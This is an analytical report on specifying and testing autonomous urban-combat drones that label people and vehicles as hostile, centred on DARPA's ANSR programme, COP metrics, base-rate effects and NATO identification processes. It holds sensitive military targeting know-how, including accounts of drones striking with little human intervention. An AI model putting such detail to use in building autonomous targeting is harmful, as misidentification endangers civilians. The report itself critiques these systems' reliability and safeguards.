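# Assuring autonomous systems that identify people and vehicles in urban combat

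## What an autonomous system is asked to do in a city

An autonomous system is a machine that is given a task and chooses its own actions without step-by-step human control. Armed forces have flown drones over cities for many years, with people steering them and watching the video. They now want drones that do the searching and much of the interpreting themselves. Such a drone would fly through a district, find the people and vehicles, work out which are hostile, and mark the results on a map that soldiers elsewhere can use. Anyone who specifies, tests or approves such a drone needs good grounds for believing that it will do this well enough in the streets where it will fly. Engineers call the work of producing those grounds assurance.

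DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, gives the clearest public description of the job. It is a research plan, not an equipment order, so it doesn't bind a military service that later buys such a drone. But it covers the job from the first instruction to the finished map, including the parts that people do today and the machine would take over.

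### The mission

Soldiers class this work as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means finding out what is in an area and what it is doing. In DARPA's version, the soldier only marks an area of interest. The system then works out on its own where it can fly and who in the area might be a threat, and plans its movements to gather as much information as possible without hitting anything.

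As it goes, the system builds a common operating picture (COP), a shared, continually updated display of where entities are, what they are and whose side they are on. An entity is any person, vehicle or group that the system tracks, and its affiliation is the label friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown (DARPA uses "adversary" or "adversarial" for hostile). The COP should also show threat corridors, which are routes where a patrol would probably meet trouble, and safe corridors, where it probably would not.

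Each symbol on the display represents a track, the system's running record of one entity, including its position, movement and labels and the uncertainty of each. To maintain a track, the system has to combine reports from several sensors and several moments into one estimate. Engineers call this fusion. DARPA wants an understanding that goes beyond labels to an entity's trajectory, its capabilities "and even intent".

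In the practice DARPA described in 2022, by contrast, soldiers either scouted ahead in person or flew a remote-controlled drone that supplied only a video feed. The operator had to give the task constant attention, telling adversaries from non-combatants, interpreting what the adversaries were doing, deciding where to look next, and keeping the drone hidden and undamaged. DARPA objects to this mental load and hopes that autonomy will reduce it, speed up missions and keep soldiers farther from danger.

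Some of that description is now out of date. *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) reports on Halley, a 2.3-kilogram drone that the US military tried out at Camp Atterbury, Indiana. Its maker, Tycho.AI, says that software on the drone judges whether an object is a target and that a person then confirms the judgement. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) describes a closed test in California in which a system from the start-up Scout AI found an unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive drone, with no human intervention in real time. Both accounts rely on the companies' claims, and neither describes a mission like ANSR's. A single truck on a closed test site is presumably much easier to pick out than a fighter's car in a street of parked cars.

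### The payload

The drone in DARPA's ANSR program would carry an "effects payload" as well as cameras. "Effects" is the military's word for what a weapon, or another device such as a jammer, does to its target. The drone would carry the payload itself to shorten the time between seeing something and acting on it.

DARPA writes that delivery is "gated by human on-the-loop", which leaves unclear whether a person must approve each delivery. In the usual vocabulary, a human in the loop must take each decision, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. "Gated" could mean that the system waits for a person's approval, which amounts to having a human in the loop. It could also mean that delivery goes ahead unless a person stops it, which is a much weaker safeguard. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to approve such a system.

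Either way, the person at the gate no longer does the identifying. Under ANSR's plan, that person starts from a label the machine has already attached, whereas under the older practice somebody had watched the video and formed a judgement from it.

In a hypothetical district, 20 of the 1,000 tracked people and vehicles are hostile. The base rate of hostility, the share of all entities that are truly hostile, is therefore 2 per cent. If the system wrongly marks one in a hundred of the other 980 as hostile, about ten people or vehicles will carry the same mark as the real 20 and be within reach of the same payload. The opposite error is also harmful. If the COP shows a hostile group as neutral, the next patrol may walk into it along a supposedly safe corridor.

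DARPA says that a drone carrying effects is safety-critical and mission-critical, so it needs strong guarantees of collision avoidance and mission performance. DARPA does not list correct identification separately. It has to be covered under mission performance, and how strictly it is guaranteed depends on how the requirement is written.

### Why cities are hard

A city makes nearly every step of this harder, starting with seeing the targets. Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024), who built the simulated missions on which ANSR's teams train and test, describe the difficulties in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*. Trees and buildings block the drone's camera. The camera detects things only at short range, so the drone has to fly low, among the obstacles. There it has to turn and tilt, and it sees its targets half hidden and at odd angles.

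Occlusion, the blocking of one object from view by another, causes errors over time as well as in single frames. When a car passes behind a building and a similar car comes out, the system has to decide whether it is the same car and the old track should continue. If the first car was labeled "hostile" and the system wrongly continues its track, it applies that label to someone else's car.

Similar cars are also common. Keno and colleagues give the example of a drone searching a square mile of city blocks for one blue Chevrolet Impala, where it may well find several. Colour and model cannot identify the right one, so the system needs another fact, such as a garage on the car's right-hand side. Light snow can even hide the colour. *NEUSIS* (2024), which describes a search system for the same family of simulated missions, also lists night, fog and leaves as obstacles.

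All of this reflects engineers' judgement about what to put into a simulator. It is good evidence of what specialists expect to go wrong, but it doesn't show how often those problems occur. The setting was a neighbourhood of houses, trees and fences, with a search area in *NEUSIS* of 500 by 500 metres, which is mild by the standards of urban combat. The problems would probably be worse in a dense city centre.

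Crowds make people hard for a camera to see and follow, but the more serious problem is that hostility is not a visible trait. Fighters in a city may live, dress and drive like everyone around them, so the evidence of hostility has to come from what they do.

DARPA's *Semantically-Aware ISR*, a request to small companies published in August 2026, lists clues such as a vehicle that stops where vehicles normally do not, a crowd that disperses unusually fast, and a heat signature at an unusual time. An object detector could not find any of these in a single frame, and DARPA rates both object detectors and large vision-language models (networks that handle pictures and text together) as weak at this kind of evidence. It adds that what matters in one engagement is clutter in the next. The clues also have innocent explanations, such as a car breaking down or a crowd running from the rain.

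Buildings also block and reflect the satellite signals that a drone uses to fix its position, and an opponent may jam those signals altogether. An error of a few tens of metres can put an entity in the wrong street on the COP. Camargos Pereira reports Tycho.AI's claim that Halley can navigate by its camera and other sensors when satellite positioning fails, which would partly solve the problem.

Radio bandwidth may be the tighter constraint. According to DARPA, video from small drones routinely exceeds what tactical radio links can carry, and electronic warfare can cut a link's capacity to a few kilobits per second. The smallest military drones also have only a few watts for computing, too little to run the largest models on board. If the video cannot get through, the person at the gate receives a label and perhaps a cropped picture, and has little with which to check the machine's identification.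 DARPA's 2026 request therefore requires each transmission to include a short chain of evidence that an operator can audit. It also rules out any weapon-release function, which ANSR's 2022 plan did not.

City districts also differ in appearance. The software that recognises cars and people consists largely of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. DARPA notes that military users are short of such data and must operate in places that are new to the system. A difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is called distribution shift, and a drone in a city can encounter it when it moves from one street to the next.

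### Trust and trustworthiness

Military writing on autonomy uses the word "trust" a great deal and often confuses it with trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, which DARPA informally defines as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on how anyone feels about it. An operator may trust a poor system that has been lucky so far, or distrust a good one after a single embarrassing mistake. Reliance is acting on the system's output. A tired operator with no time to check may rely on labels that he would say he does not trust.

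The definition of trustworthiness from 2022 still stands on DARPA's *ANSR*, the programme's web page, and it has three parts:

- The system is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", that is, to changes that could plausibly occur in its setting, such as snow or a different mix of vehicles, and to changes that an opponent makes on purpose.
- It has the support of an assurance framework, which creates evidence of different kinds and analyses it in order to assess safety and risk.
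- It is predictable with respect to some specification and to models of "fitness".

The part about the assurance framework concerns the evidence for a machine's reliability, not the machine's behaviour. If two drones are identical but only one has a body of evidence behind it, only that one could be trustworthy in this sense. This is defensible, because a buyer cannot see reliability directly and can see only the evidence for it.

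The predictability part of the definition has a gap that is harder to close. A soldier has to trust the system with an underspecified task, such as searching a district and finding out who is dangerous, but predictability can only be measured against a specification. Somebody has to turn the task into a specification, and the system can get wrong whatever they leave out and still satisfy the definition. DARPA concedes that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, and it made measuring it a separate research topic.

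### The programme and its status

ANSR's approach is to use neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, maps or logic. In the press statement that launched the programme, DARPA (2022) justified this approach by saying that learned software lacks transparency and robustness, while systems of hand-written knowledge can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The agency divided the work into four technical areas, and DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the organisations that would do it.

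| Technical area | Work | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms and architectures | Build the neuro-symbolic software | Carnegie Mellon University; Collins Aerospace; Monash University; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley; University of California, Los Angeles; University of Central Florida; Vanderbilt University |
| 2. Specification and assurance | Derive evidence that the software is correct; quantify the risks to the mission | SRI International; Vanderbilt University; University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
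| 3. Platforms and capability demonstration | Provide the drone, the simulator and the challenge problems | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| 4. Assurance assays and evaluation | Test the results and attack the assurance claims | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

All four organisations in the assurance area also build algorithms. DARPA let bidders combine these two areas, but no others, in a single proposal. This makes sense because software is easier to assure when its builders plan for assurance from the start. But the people who argue for a system may be close colleagues of the people who made it. The Applied Physics Laboratory provides the independent check as the red team, probing the claims as an opponent would.

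The plan had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. Phase 1 was to test parts of the mission separately. Some experiments would test flight decisions assuming perfect perception, some would test understanding of the scene while a human guided the flight, and some would test the building of the COP assuming both problems were solved. Testing the parts separately makes an error easier to trace, but it cannot show how errors compound, as when a poor view produces a wrong label and the wrong label sends the drone to look in the wrong place. Phase 2 was to join the parts into complete missions and score them on measures including the completeness, accuracy and timeliness of the COP. Phase 3 was to end in live exercises at Defense Department facilities, with feedback from soldiers.

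DARPA told bidders to budget from 5 January 2023. On that schedule, Phase 1 would have ended in July 2024 and Phase 2 in October 2025, and Phase 3 would run until January 2027, though the real dates may differ. Keno and colleagues reported in September 2024 that the teams had used the simulator for an interim Phase 1 evaluation. The simulator had supplied more than 9,000 variations of its search scenarios, all in a suburban neighbourhood. The move to a denser city and the live field tests were still to come.

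As of October 2026, no results of a live ANSR exercise appear to be public. In February 2026, DARPA's programme page still had no results of any kind. This does not prove that the programme failed, because the original schedule gives the last phase three more months, and DARPA may never publish what happens on a military range.

Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, a defence analyst's commentary, cites the Pentagon's June 2025 budget request for the programme's budget, which was $9.62 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. The analyst attributes the fall in 2026 to an accounting realignment and, probably, to the programme's approaching end. But on the original schedule, fiscal 2026 covers most of Phase 3, and $4 million seems low for a year of live flying with several teams. DARPA may have shortened the phase, paid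 for it earlier or scaled down the exercises.

Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a participant's page about its own project, says the claimed advantages of neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The page is undated and probably describes the project's starting point, but no public ANSR result has yet shown otherwise for a real city. DARPA is still funding research on the same problems. Its newer *CLARA* programme again tries to join automated reasoning to machine learning for high assurance. The small-drone request of August 2026 asks for prototypes that can recognise suspicious behaviour amid clutter and partial occlusion, which suggests that the agency does not consider that part of the job done.

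## Turning the mission into requirements that can be tested

DARPA wants ANSR's system to produce a "comprehensive, timely, and accurate" COP. That requirement cannot be tested until somebody decides what to measure and how good the result must be. Air-defence engineers faced the same problem more than twenty years ago, and much of what they worked out also applies to urban combat.

### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

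The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines standard measures for the picture of the sky that American ships, aircraft and ground units share. It starts with completeness:

Completeness = entities with at least one track ÷ all entities present

Suppose the hypothetical district contains 1,250 people and vehicles, and the system tracks the 1,000 in the example. The COP is then 80 per cent complete. A system could raise that score by starting a track at every video flicker, so the task force also counts spurious tracks, which match no real object, and the number of tracks per tracked object. If the COP shows 1,100 tracks and 50 match nothing, 4.5 per cent are spurious. The other 1,050 tracks cover 1,000 objects, so some objects have more than one track.

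Accuracy needs one formula for position and another for identity:

Position error = √(sum of squared distances between tracks and their entities ÷ number of those tracks)

Identification correctness = tracked entities with the correct label ÷ all tracked entities

Squaring the distances gives large errors more weight. Stone Soup's *Track-to-truth metrics*, the documentation of a software library that computes these measures, uses a plain average instead. If nine tracks are 1 metre off and a tenth is 100 metres off, the plain average is about 11 metres and the task force's formula gives about 32. The system would therefore meet a contract requirement of "a position error below 15 metres" under the plain average but fail it under the task force's formula. Stone Soup also scores identity from the last label a track carried, so a car that the system marked hostile for ten minutes and neutral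 at the end would count as neutral throughout.

The task force scores identification separately for objects that are truly friendly, hostile and neutral. It counts "unknown" as not identified rather than wrong, so a system can avoid mistakes by leaving hard cases unlabelled. A tester therefore has to record what share of entities received a label. The final definition of "correct" depends on the scenario and the commander's judgement. In the task force's example, labelling a hostile aircraft "suspect" counts as correct.

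The choice of denominator matters more in a city than in the sky, because more entities are hidden from sensors. If 25 of the district's 1,250 entities are hostile, and the system tracks 20 of those and labels 19 correctly, identification correctness for hostile entities is 95 per cent. That figure leaves out the five hostile entities that the system never tracked. Only 19 of the 25, or 76 per cent, appear as hostile on the COP.

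For timeliness the task force gives no formula. It argues that late data already lowers the other scores, and it leaves delays to more detailed measures, such as the time between information becoming available and reaching the person who needs it. A related Pentagon requirement that it quotes says that identification must not delay any weapon by more than "XX seconds", so the published version lacks the one number a tester would need. For a COP of a city, a workable formula would be:

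Timeliness = tracked entities whose displayed data are at most *d* seconds old ÷ all tracked entities

The age should run from the moment the camera captured the entity, because counting from transmission would leave any delay on board the drone out of the score. The limit *d* depends on how the entity is moving. A car at 36 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in 20 seconds and is probably in another street by then, while the symbol for a parked car can be much older and still be accurate.

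Improving one of these measures can worsen another. *NEUSIS* tests its system with and without a step that gathers evidence about each car and reports the car only when confidence exceeds a set level. With this step, the share of targets found rose from 40 to 62 per cent, but the average time to the first target rose from 52 to 61 seconds, and to the second from 81 to 98 seconds. A requirement to report the first target within a minute on average would have passed only the version that found fewer targets.

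Lowering the confidence threshold instead produces earlier and more numerous reports, but more of them are false. A slow radio link creates another conflict, between updating every track and updating the most important ones quickly. If one track update takes 400 bits and the link carries 4,000 bits a second, refreshing all 1,000 tracks takes 100 seconds. Sending only the 100 most important takes 10 seconds but leaves the rest out of date. A developer should therefore report all the scores from the same runs at the same settings. Otherwise, the completeness score may come from a run with a low threshold and the accuracy score from a run with a high one.

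### ANSR's numerical targets

DARPA's 2022 plan set two general targets. Performance should improve by an order of magnitude over current baselines, and should fall by less than 5 per cent when testers vary a scene, for example by changing the types of entities in it or how they move.

The baseline was a remote-controlled drone with the best machine learning of the day. DARPA projected that such software would recognise 60 per cent of objects in video and images, given a moderate amount of training data. For activities, it assumed 30 to 40 per cent or less, based on 2020 results on ActivityNet, a public benchmark of videos of human activities. These figures reflect DARPA's view of the field in 2022, so a tester today would have to measure a new baseline.

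The tenfold target needs interpretation, since 60 per cent accuracy cannot rise tenfold. It most naturally means a tenfold cut in errors. The error rate would then fall from 40 per cent to 4 per cent for object recognition, and from at least 60 or 70 per cent to roughly 6 or 7 per cent for activity recognition. DARPA asked the evaluation team to refine the metrics and identify the baselines, so the plan left the target's exact meaning open.

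Whether a system meets the tenfold target can depend on which measure is used. *NEUSIS* compares its system with a baseline assembled from components that ANSR had originally selected. On F1, a common score that combines the share of reports that are right with the share of targets found, the baseline got 4.4 out of 100 and the new system got 52.1, almost twelve times as much. The share of targets found only about doubled, from 30 to 62 per cent. The new system therefore meets the tenfold target on F1 but falls far short of it on the share of targets found.

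The 5 per cent limit on lost performance has a similar weakness. It compares a system with itself, so a poor system passes if it performs no worse in snow. The limit is useful only if the requirement also sets a minimum level of performance and specifies the variations and their range.

### The base rate

Developers usually describe a detector with two rates. The detection rate is the share of hostile entities that the system labels hostile. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other entities that it also labels hostile. A soldier looking at a hostile symbol on the COP needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that the symbol is right:

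Share of hostile labels that are right = correct hostile labels ÷ all hostile labels

In the earlier example of 1,000 tracked entities, 20 of them hostile, a system with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent labels 19 of the 20 correctly. It also labels 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49, as hostile. Of the 68 hostile symbols on the COP, only 19, or 28 per cent, are correct.

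| False-alarm rate | Wrong hostile labels | Correct hostile labels | Share of hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 19 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 4.9 | 19 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.02% | 0.2 | 19 | 99% |

Detecting more of the hostile entities would hardly raise the share of hostile labels that are right. If the system found all 20 and kept its 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 20 of its 69 hostile labels would be right, or 29 per cent. Almost all the wrong labels come from the non-hostile majority, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. For 99 per cent of hostile labels to be right, that rate must be near 0.02 per cent, or about one false alarm in every five such districts.

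The share of hostile labels that are correct also depends on how many hostile entities are in the district. At the original rates of 95 and 5 per cent, 83 per cent of hostile labels are correct if 200 of the 1,000 entities are hostile, but under 4 per cent are correct if only two are. This makes staged tests misleading. If half the vehicles on a test range represent hostile ones, 95 per cent of hostile labels will be correct, compared with 28 per cent when the same software is used in the example district.

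The task force's identification scores would not reveal the problem, because they all start with the true objects and measure which labels those objects received. In the district, the score would be 95 per cent for hostile entities and could also be 95 per cent for the rest. A requirement for a COP that marks people as hostile therefore needs a separate score for the share of hostile labels that are correct, at a stated base rate.

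The requirement must also specify whether the false-alarm rate applies to each image or to each entity over a mission. The calculation assumes one decision per entity, but a camera system may judge the same car hundreds of times. At a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per cent per look, a harmless car has about a 2 per cent chance of being labelled hostile at least once in 100 independent looks. The true figure may be higher or lower, because real errors are rarely independent and combining evidence about one entity can remove many of them.

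### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy is the share of all entities that receive the right label. If the only labels are hostile and not hostile, the system with 5 per cent false alarms gets 950 of 1,000 right, or 95 per cent. A system that never labels anything hostile gets 98 per cent, even though it misses all 20 threats and the first system finds 19. It scores higher because the metric treats all errors alike and most entities are not hostile.

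The success rate that search researchers often use has a different weakness. As *NEUSIS* acknowledges, it hardly penalises wrong reports. The *NEUSIS* baseline scored much better on targets found than on F1 because it scattered false reports over the map, and a target counted as found if any one report fell within 5 metres of it. The 5-metre rule may also be generous for a row of parked cars, where a report on the next car along could count as a hit.

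F1 is better, but it combines the two kinds of error into one score. The example system finds 95 per cent of the hostile entities, but only 28 per cent of its hostile labels are correct, which gives an F1 of about 43 per cent. A system with the two percentages swapped would have the same F1, but it would miss 14 of the 20 hostile entities instead of raising many false alarms.

ANSR's 5 per cent limit could fail for the same reason if someone applied it to average accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the district's average accuracy is 99.4 per cent. Suppose snow raises the number of wrong hostile labels from 5 to 54. Average accuracy drops to about 94.5 per cent. The loss is slightly under 5 per cent, so the system passes, even though the share of hostile labels that are right has fallen from 80 to 26 per cent.

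Researchers have begun to report more metrics. *Towards Embodied Air-Ground Cooperative Object Search* (2026), a benchmark in which a drone and a ground robot look for an object together, uses nine. One measures how early the drone gets a valid view of the target, and another whether the robot correctly confirms or rejects a candidate. The benchmark also compares how often the robot reaches a place from which it could confirm the target with how often it confirms correctly. The difference shows how much of the failure happens after the robot has reached the right place.

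### Limits for each kind of error and each use

Three errors need separate limits: a civilian labelled hostile, a friend labelled hostile and a hostile entity missed. A single false-alarm rate would combine the first two. Suppose 50 of the 980 non-hostile entities are friendly soldiers and vehicles. At an overall false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the system makes about five wrong hostile labels. If all five are on friends, one friend in ten is labelled hostile, even though the overall rate looks excellent. This is plausible because friendly soldiers carry weapons and move in groups, so they look more like the enemy than most civilians do.

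Some missed hostile entities are also more dangerous than others. If the COP labels a fighter "unknown", a patrol will probably stay wary. If it labels him "neutral" or has no track of him, the patrol has no warning.

How strict each limit should be depends on what people do with the COP.

| Use | Cost of a wrong hostile label | Cost of a missed hostile entity | Strictest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
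| Choosing a route | A detour, or no route that looks safe | A patrol walks into an ambush | Hostile entities missed along the route |
| Cueing a search | Time spent on a second look | Nobody looks there | Hostile entities missed in the time available |
| Supporting an attack | A civilian or friend may die | A threat remains | Civilians and friends labelled hostile |

Even the system whose labels are correct 28 per cent of the time may be worth having for cueing a search. It narrows 1,000 entities to 68 that need a second look, which takes 34 minutes at 30 seconds each. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the drone can stay up.

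The same 68 symbols would be much less useful for choosing a route. The 49 false ones could make every street look dangerous, and soldiers who learn this may start ignoring the symbols. Average completeness across the district is also a poor measure here, because a patrol on one street gains nothing from good coverage of the next. The requirement should apply to each stretch of route that the COP presents as safe.

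An attack needs by far the lowest false-alarm rates. Even if 99 per cent of hostile labels are right, attacking on the label alone would hit the wrong person or vehicle about once in every hundred attacks. Commanders and lawyers would have to decide whether that is acceptable. According to Military Times, every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator because of the risk to civilians. The false-alarm rate still needs a limit, since the operator may have little information besides the label.

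The task force drew a similar distinction for position. The position of a distant aircraft that nobody intends to engage only has to be accurate enough to keep the aircraft from being confused with others. Once a commander orders an engagement, the positions of the target and everything near it must be more accurate, and the requirement is strictest when one unit fires on another unit's sensor data. All users of the drone's COP see the same symbol, so a label that is good enough to justify sending a camera for a second look may also reach somebody who is choosing a target. The symbol should therefore show which uses its evidence supports.

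### Stating the conditions of use

Each of these limits holds only under certain conditions, which the requirement has to name. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that did well under perfect conditions, when looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. When the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but still reported 90 per cent confidence.

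A usable statement for the example district might look like this. The values are invented.

| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Area | Houses of up to three storeys inside a marked boundary, flown at 20 to 40 metres |
| Weather | No snow or fog; wind up to 8 metres a second |
| Light | Daylight, from half an hour after sunrise to half an hour before sunset |
| Density | Up to 1,250 people and vehicles, with 1 to 5 per cent hostile |
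| Entity types | Adults on foot, cars and vans; no claim for motorcycles or buses |
| Time limits | Search finished in 20 minutes; data on moving entities at most 10 seconds old |

The line on density includes the base rate, the share of entities that are hostile, which nobody knows before the search. If a system detects 95 per cent of hostile entities and wrongly labels 0.5 per cent of the others as hostile, 91 per cent of its hostile labels are right when one entity in 20 is hostile, but only 66 per cent when one in 100 is. The system should therefore meet the requirement at the lowest plausible base rate.

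ANSR's simulator already works with statements of this kind. Keno and colleagues describe scenario files that give the search area as a polygon, with optional earliest and latest times, and list zones the drone must avoid, sometimes only during certain minutes. Other settings control the drone's height, snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, leaves and camera noise. Software can read these files, so a tester can check whether a flight falls within the stated conditions. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) does something similar for physical tests of small drones in dense urban areas. Each test method lists the parameters a tester can vary, defines the metrics and gives the procedure, so another team could repeat the test.

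A system may work at dusk and work in rain but fail when it rains at dusk. Six conditions with three levels each give 729 combinations, far more than anyone will test in the field. The requirement should specify which combinations it covers, because the people preparing the assurance case will later have to compare them with the assured region, the conditions for which evidence exists.

A single score averaged over all conditions can't replace a separate score for each condition. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven, the US military's software for finding things in images, identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures are second-hand and too old to judge Maven by today, but they show how an average depends on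 the mix of conditions. If a quarter of the images came from bad conditions, with 30 per cent correct, and the rest from good conditions, with 70 per cent correct, the average would be 60 per cent. In a winter campaign with half the images from bad conditions, the same software would average 50 per cent.

Some conditions of use are easy to overlook because the test supplied them. The targets in the *NEUSIS* tests were sedans or SUVs in one of eight colours, each with a description that fitted no other car in the search area, and the drone had five minutes to find them. The drone started each mission with an exact three-dimensional map of the walls, trees and roads, and relied on accurate satellite position data throughout. *NEUSIS* states that the system depends on these inputs. A requirement based on the system's scores would have to list the map and the satellite signal as conditions of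 use, along with the weather.

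## Telling friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles apart

A drone's camera picks up a man hurrying along a street with something long in his hand. Before the system can label him on the common operational picture (COP), it has to work out what he is, what he is doing and whose side he is on. A single sharp image may show whether he is a man with a rifle or a man with a length of pipe. Working out what he is doing requires video, because hurrying home and closing in on a patrol look alike for the first few seconds. No image shows whose side he is on, so the system has to infer that from his equipment, his behaviour and facts outside the image, such as who controls the street.

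The labels "soldier" and "tank" don't establish affiliation, though they are easily read that way. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a system could recognise every T-72 and still fail to distinguish the hostile ones. Separating the question of what something is from whether it is hostile also helps diagnose errors. A better camera might help if the system mistook a pipe for a rifle, but not if the man really had a rifle and was guarding a shop.

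*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the final report of a Canadian project on how soldiers tell friend from foe, divides the soldier's task into five stages: detect, classify, recognise, identify and act. Image-recognition software has made most of its progress on the early stages, but soldiers judge affiliation in the later ones.

### The identity categories

American forces draw their maps according to MIL-STD-2525, a standard of the US Department of Defense (DOD). NATO's counterpart is APP-6. The current American edition is DOD's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022). In the edition before it, DOD listed six identities, with definitions from a NATO agreement called STANAG 1241:

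| Identity | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Assumed friend | Taken for a friend because of its characteristics, behaviour or origin | Cyan |
| Neutral | Appears neither to support nor to oppose friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | Red |
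| Hostile | A threat to friendly forces, judging by its characteristics, behaviour or origin | Red |
| Unknown | Evaluated but not identified | Yellow |

Another label, "pending", marks tracks that have not yet gone through identification. A tester should count these separately from "unknown" tracks, because many pending tracks suggest that the system is slow, while many unknown ones suggest that it lacks evidence.

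A COP that offers only the labels friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown cannot show partial evidence that someone is hostile. The system must label that person "unknown", which hides the evidence, or "hostile", which overstates it. A "suspect" label solves that problem, but its symbol is red like the "hostile" symbol and differs only in outline. A soldier could easily confuse the two on a small screen in bright sunlight.

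Under DOD's definition, "hostile" describes a threat and does not in itself give anyone permission to attack. It is also separate from whether an entity is civil or military. DOD's examples include a civilian car in friendly, neutral, unknown and hostile versions. Maps may show civilian symbols in purple, except suspect and hostile ones, which stay red. A civilian car therefore loses its civilian colour as soon as the system classifies it as suspect, which is when an operator would most need to be reminded that it is civilian.

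Some of the vocabulary suits the sea better than a city. For example, DOD calls a suspect surface track a "traveler" if it follows a recognised travel route, but nearly every car in a city follows such a route.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative evidence

Engineers call evidence cooperative when the person or vehicle being identified helps to provide it. For example, a transponder answers a coded radio query, or a friendly unit reports its own position, which is called blue-force tracking. Anything the system observes without such help is non-cooperative evidence.

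| Evidence | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | This is a friend, or a registered civilian ship or aircraft | The device is faulty, switched off or in the wrong hands |
| Reported friendly position | A friend is near this spot | The report is old or imprecise, so the wrong track gets the label |
| Appearance | This is a tank, a van or a person in uniform | Both sides use the same vehicles; fighters wear civilian clothes |
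| Equipment | This person is armed | Police and guards carry weapons; a tool can look like one |
| Behaviour | This person is watching the patrol | So are the neighbours |
| Place | This house has served as a firing position | A family may live there |

Cooperative evidence is usually stronger than non-cooperative evidence, but a valid reply can show only that someone is friendly. Hostile fighters won't identify themselves as hostile, so that label always depends on non-cooperative evidence.

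In an inhabited street, a missing reply is almost no evidence that a person or vehicle is hostile, because civilians don't carry military transponders. Suppose the example district's 1,000 tracked entities are 50 friends, 20 hostile entities and 930 civilians, and 45 of the friends answer a query. Of the 955 entities that don't answer, 20 are hostile, or 2.1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of all entities before the query. If there were no civilians, only 25 entities would be silent, and 80 per cent of them would be hostile. An air-defence crew may therefore have some reason to fear an aircraft that doesn't answer when there is no civil air traffic.

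*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018), an Airbus engineer's account of identification software for ships and ground forces, shows how to handle a missing signal properly. Its example is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the transponder that ships use to avoid collisions. The software treats "AIS not received" as a report with its own probability for each class of ship. If most enemy warships and most fishing boats in an area don't transmit AIS, a missing signal does little to tell them apart. Bodenmüller also warns that AIS messages are easy to fake, so the software checks them against stored records and alerts the operator to discrepancies.

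### Combining two cues

A cue such as a visible rifle is useful to the extent that it is commoner among hostile entities than among others. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the cue if the entity is hostile ÷ chance of the cue if it is not

Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for updating a probability, which is simplest in odds:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each cue

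The example district's base rate of 2 per cent equals odds of 1 to 49. Suppose the system detects a cue with a likelihood ratio of 10, and then another with a ratio of 3.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of being hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| First cue, ratio 10 | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Both cues, second ratio 3 | 30 to 49 | 38% |
| Both cues, but the second mostly repeats the first, ratio 1.2 | 12 to 49 | 20% |

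Two incriminating cues still leave a 62 per cent chance that the man is not hostile. For a 99 per cent chance that he is hostile, the cues' likelihood ratios would have to multiply to about 4,850. That would take four independent cues with a ratio of 10 each.

The last row of the table shows what happens when cues overlap. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether a man is hostile, seeing one cue makes the other no more or less likely. Suppose two networks both report a rifle from the same blurred picture. A shadow that causes a false report from one will usually cause a false report from the other, so the cues are not independent. The second network may have a ratio of 3 when measured on everyone in the district, but the right figure is its ratio among people for whom the first network has already reported a rifle.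 If the second network also reports a rifle for 90 per cent of the hostile people in that group and 75 per cent of the others, that ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2.

Overlap can also be less obvious. If the system starts from a higher base rate because the street is dangerous, and then counts the man's presence in that street as a cue, it uses the same fact twice. A related problem, in which one report reaches the system by several routes, is part of sensor fusion.

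The final probability also depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same two independent cues, a starting probability of 1 per cent gives a final probability of 23 per cent, and a starting probability of 4 per cent gives 56 per cent. A system that displays "38 per cent" should therefore show the range instead.

### NATO's combining process

NATO has standardised a calculation of this kind in STANAG 4162, the identification data combining process. Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, built a prototype from a draft of the agreement. Their description and Bodenmüller's agree on the main steps:

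1. The software links a sensor's report to a track.
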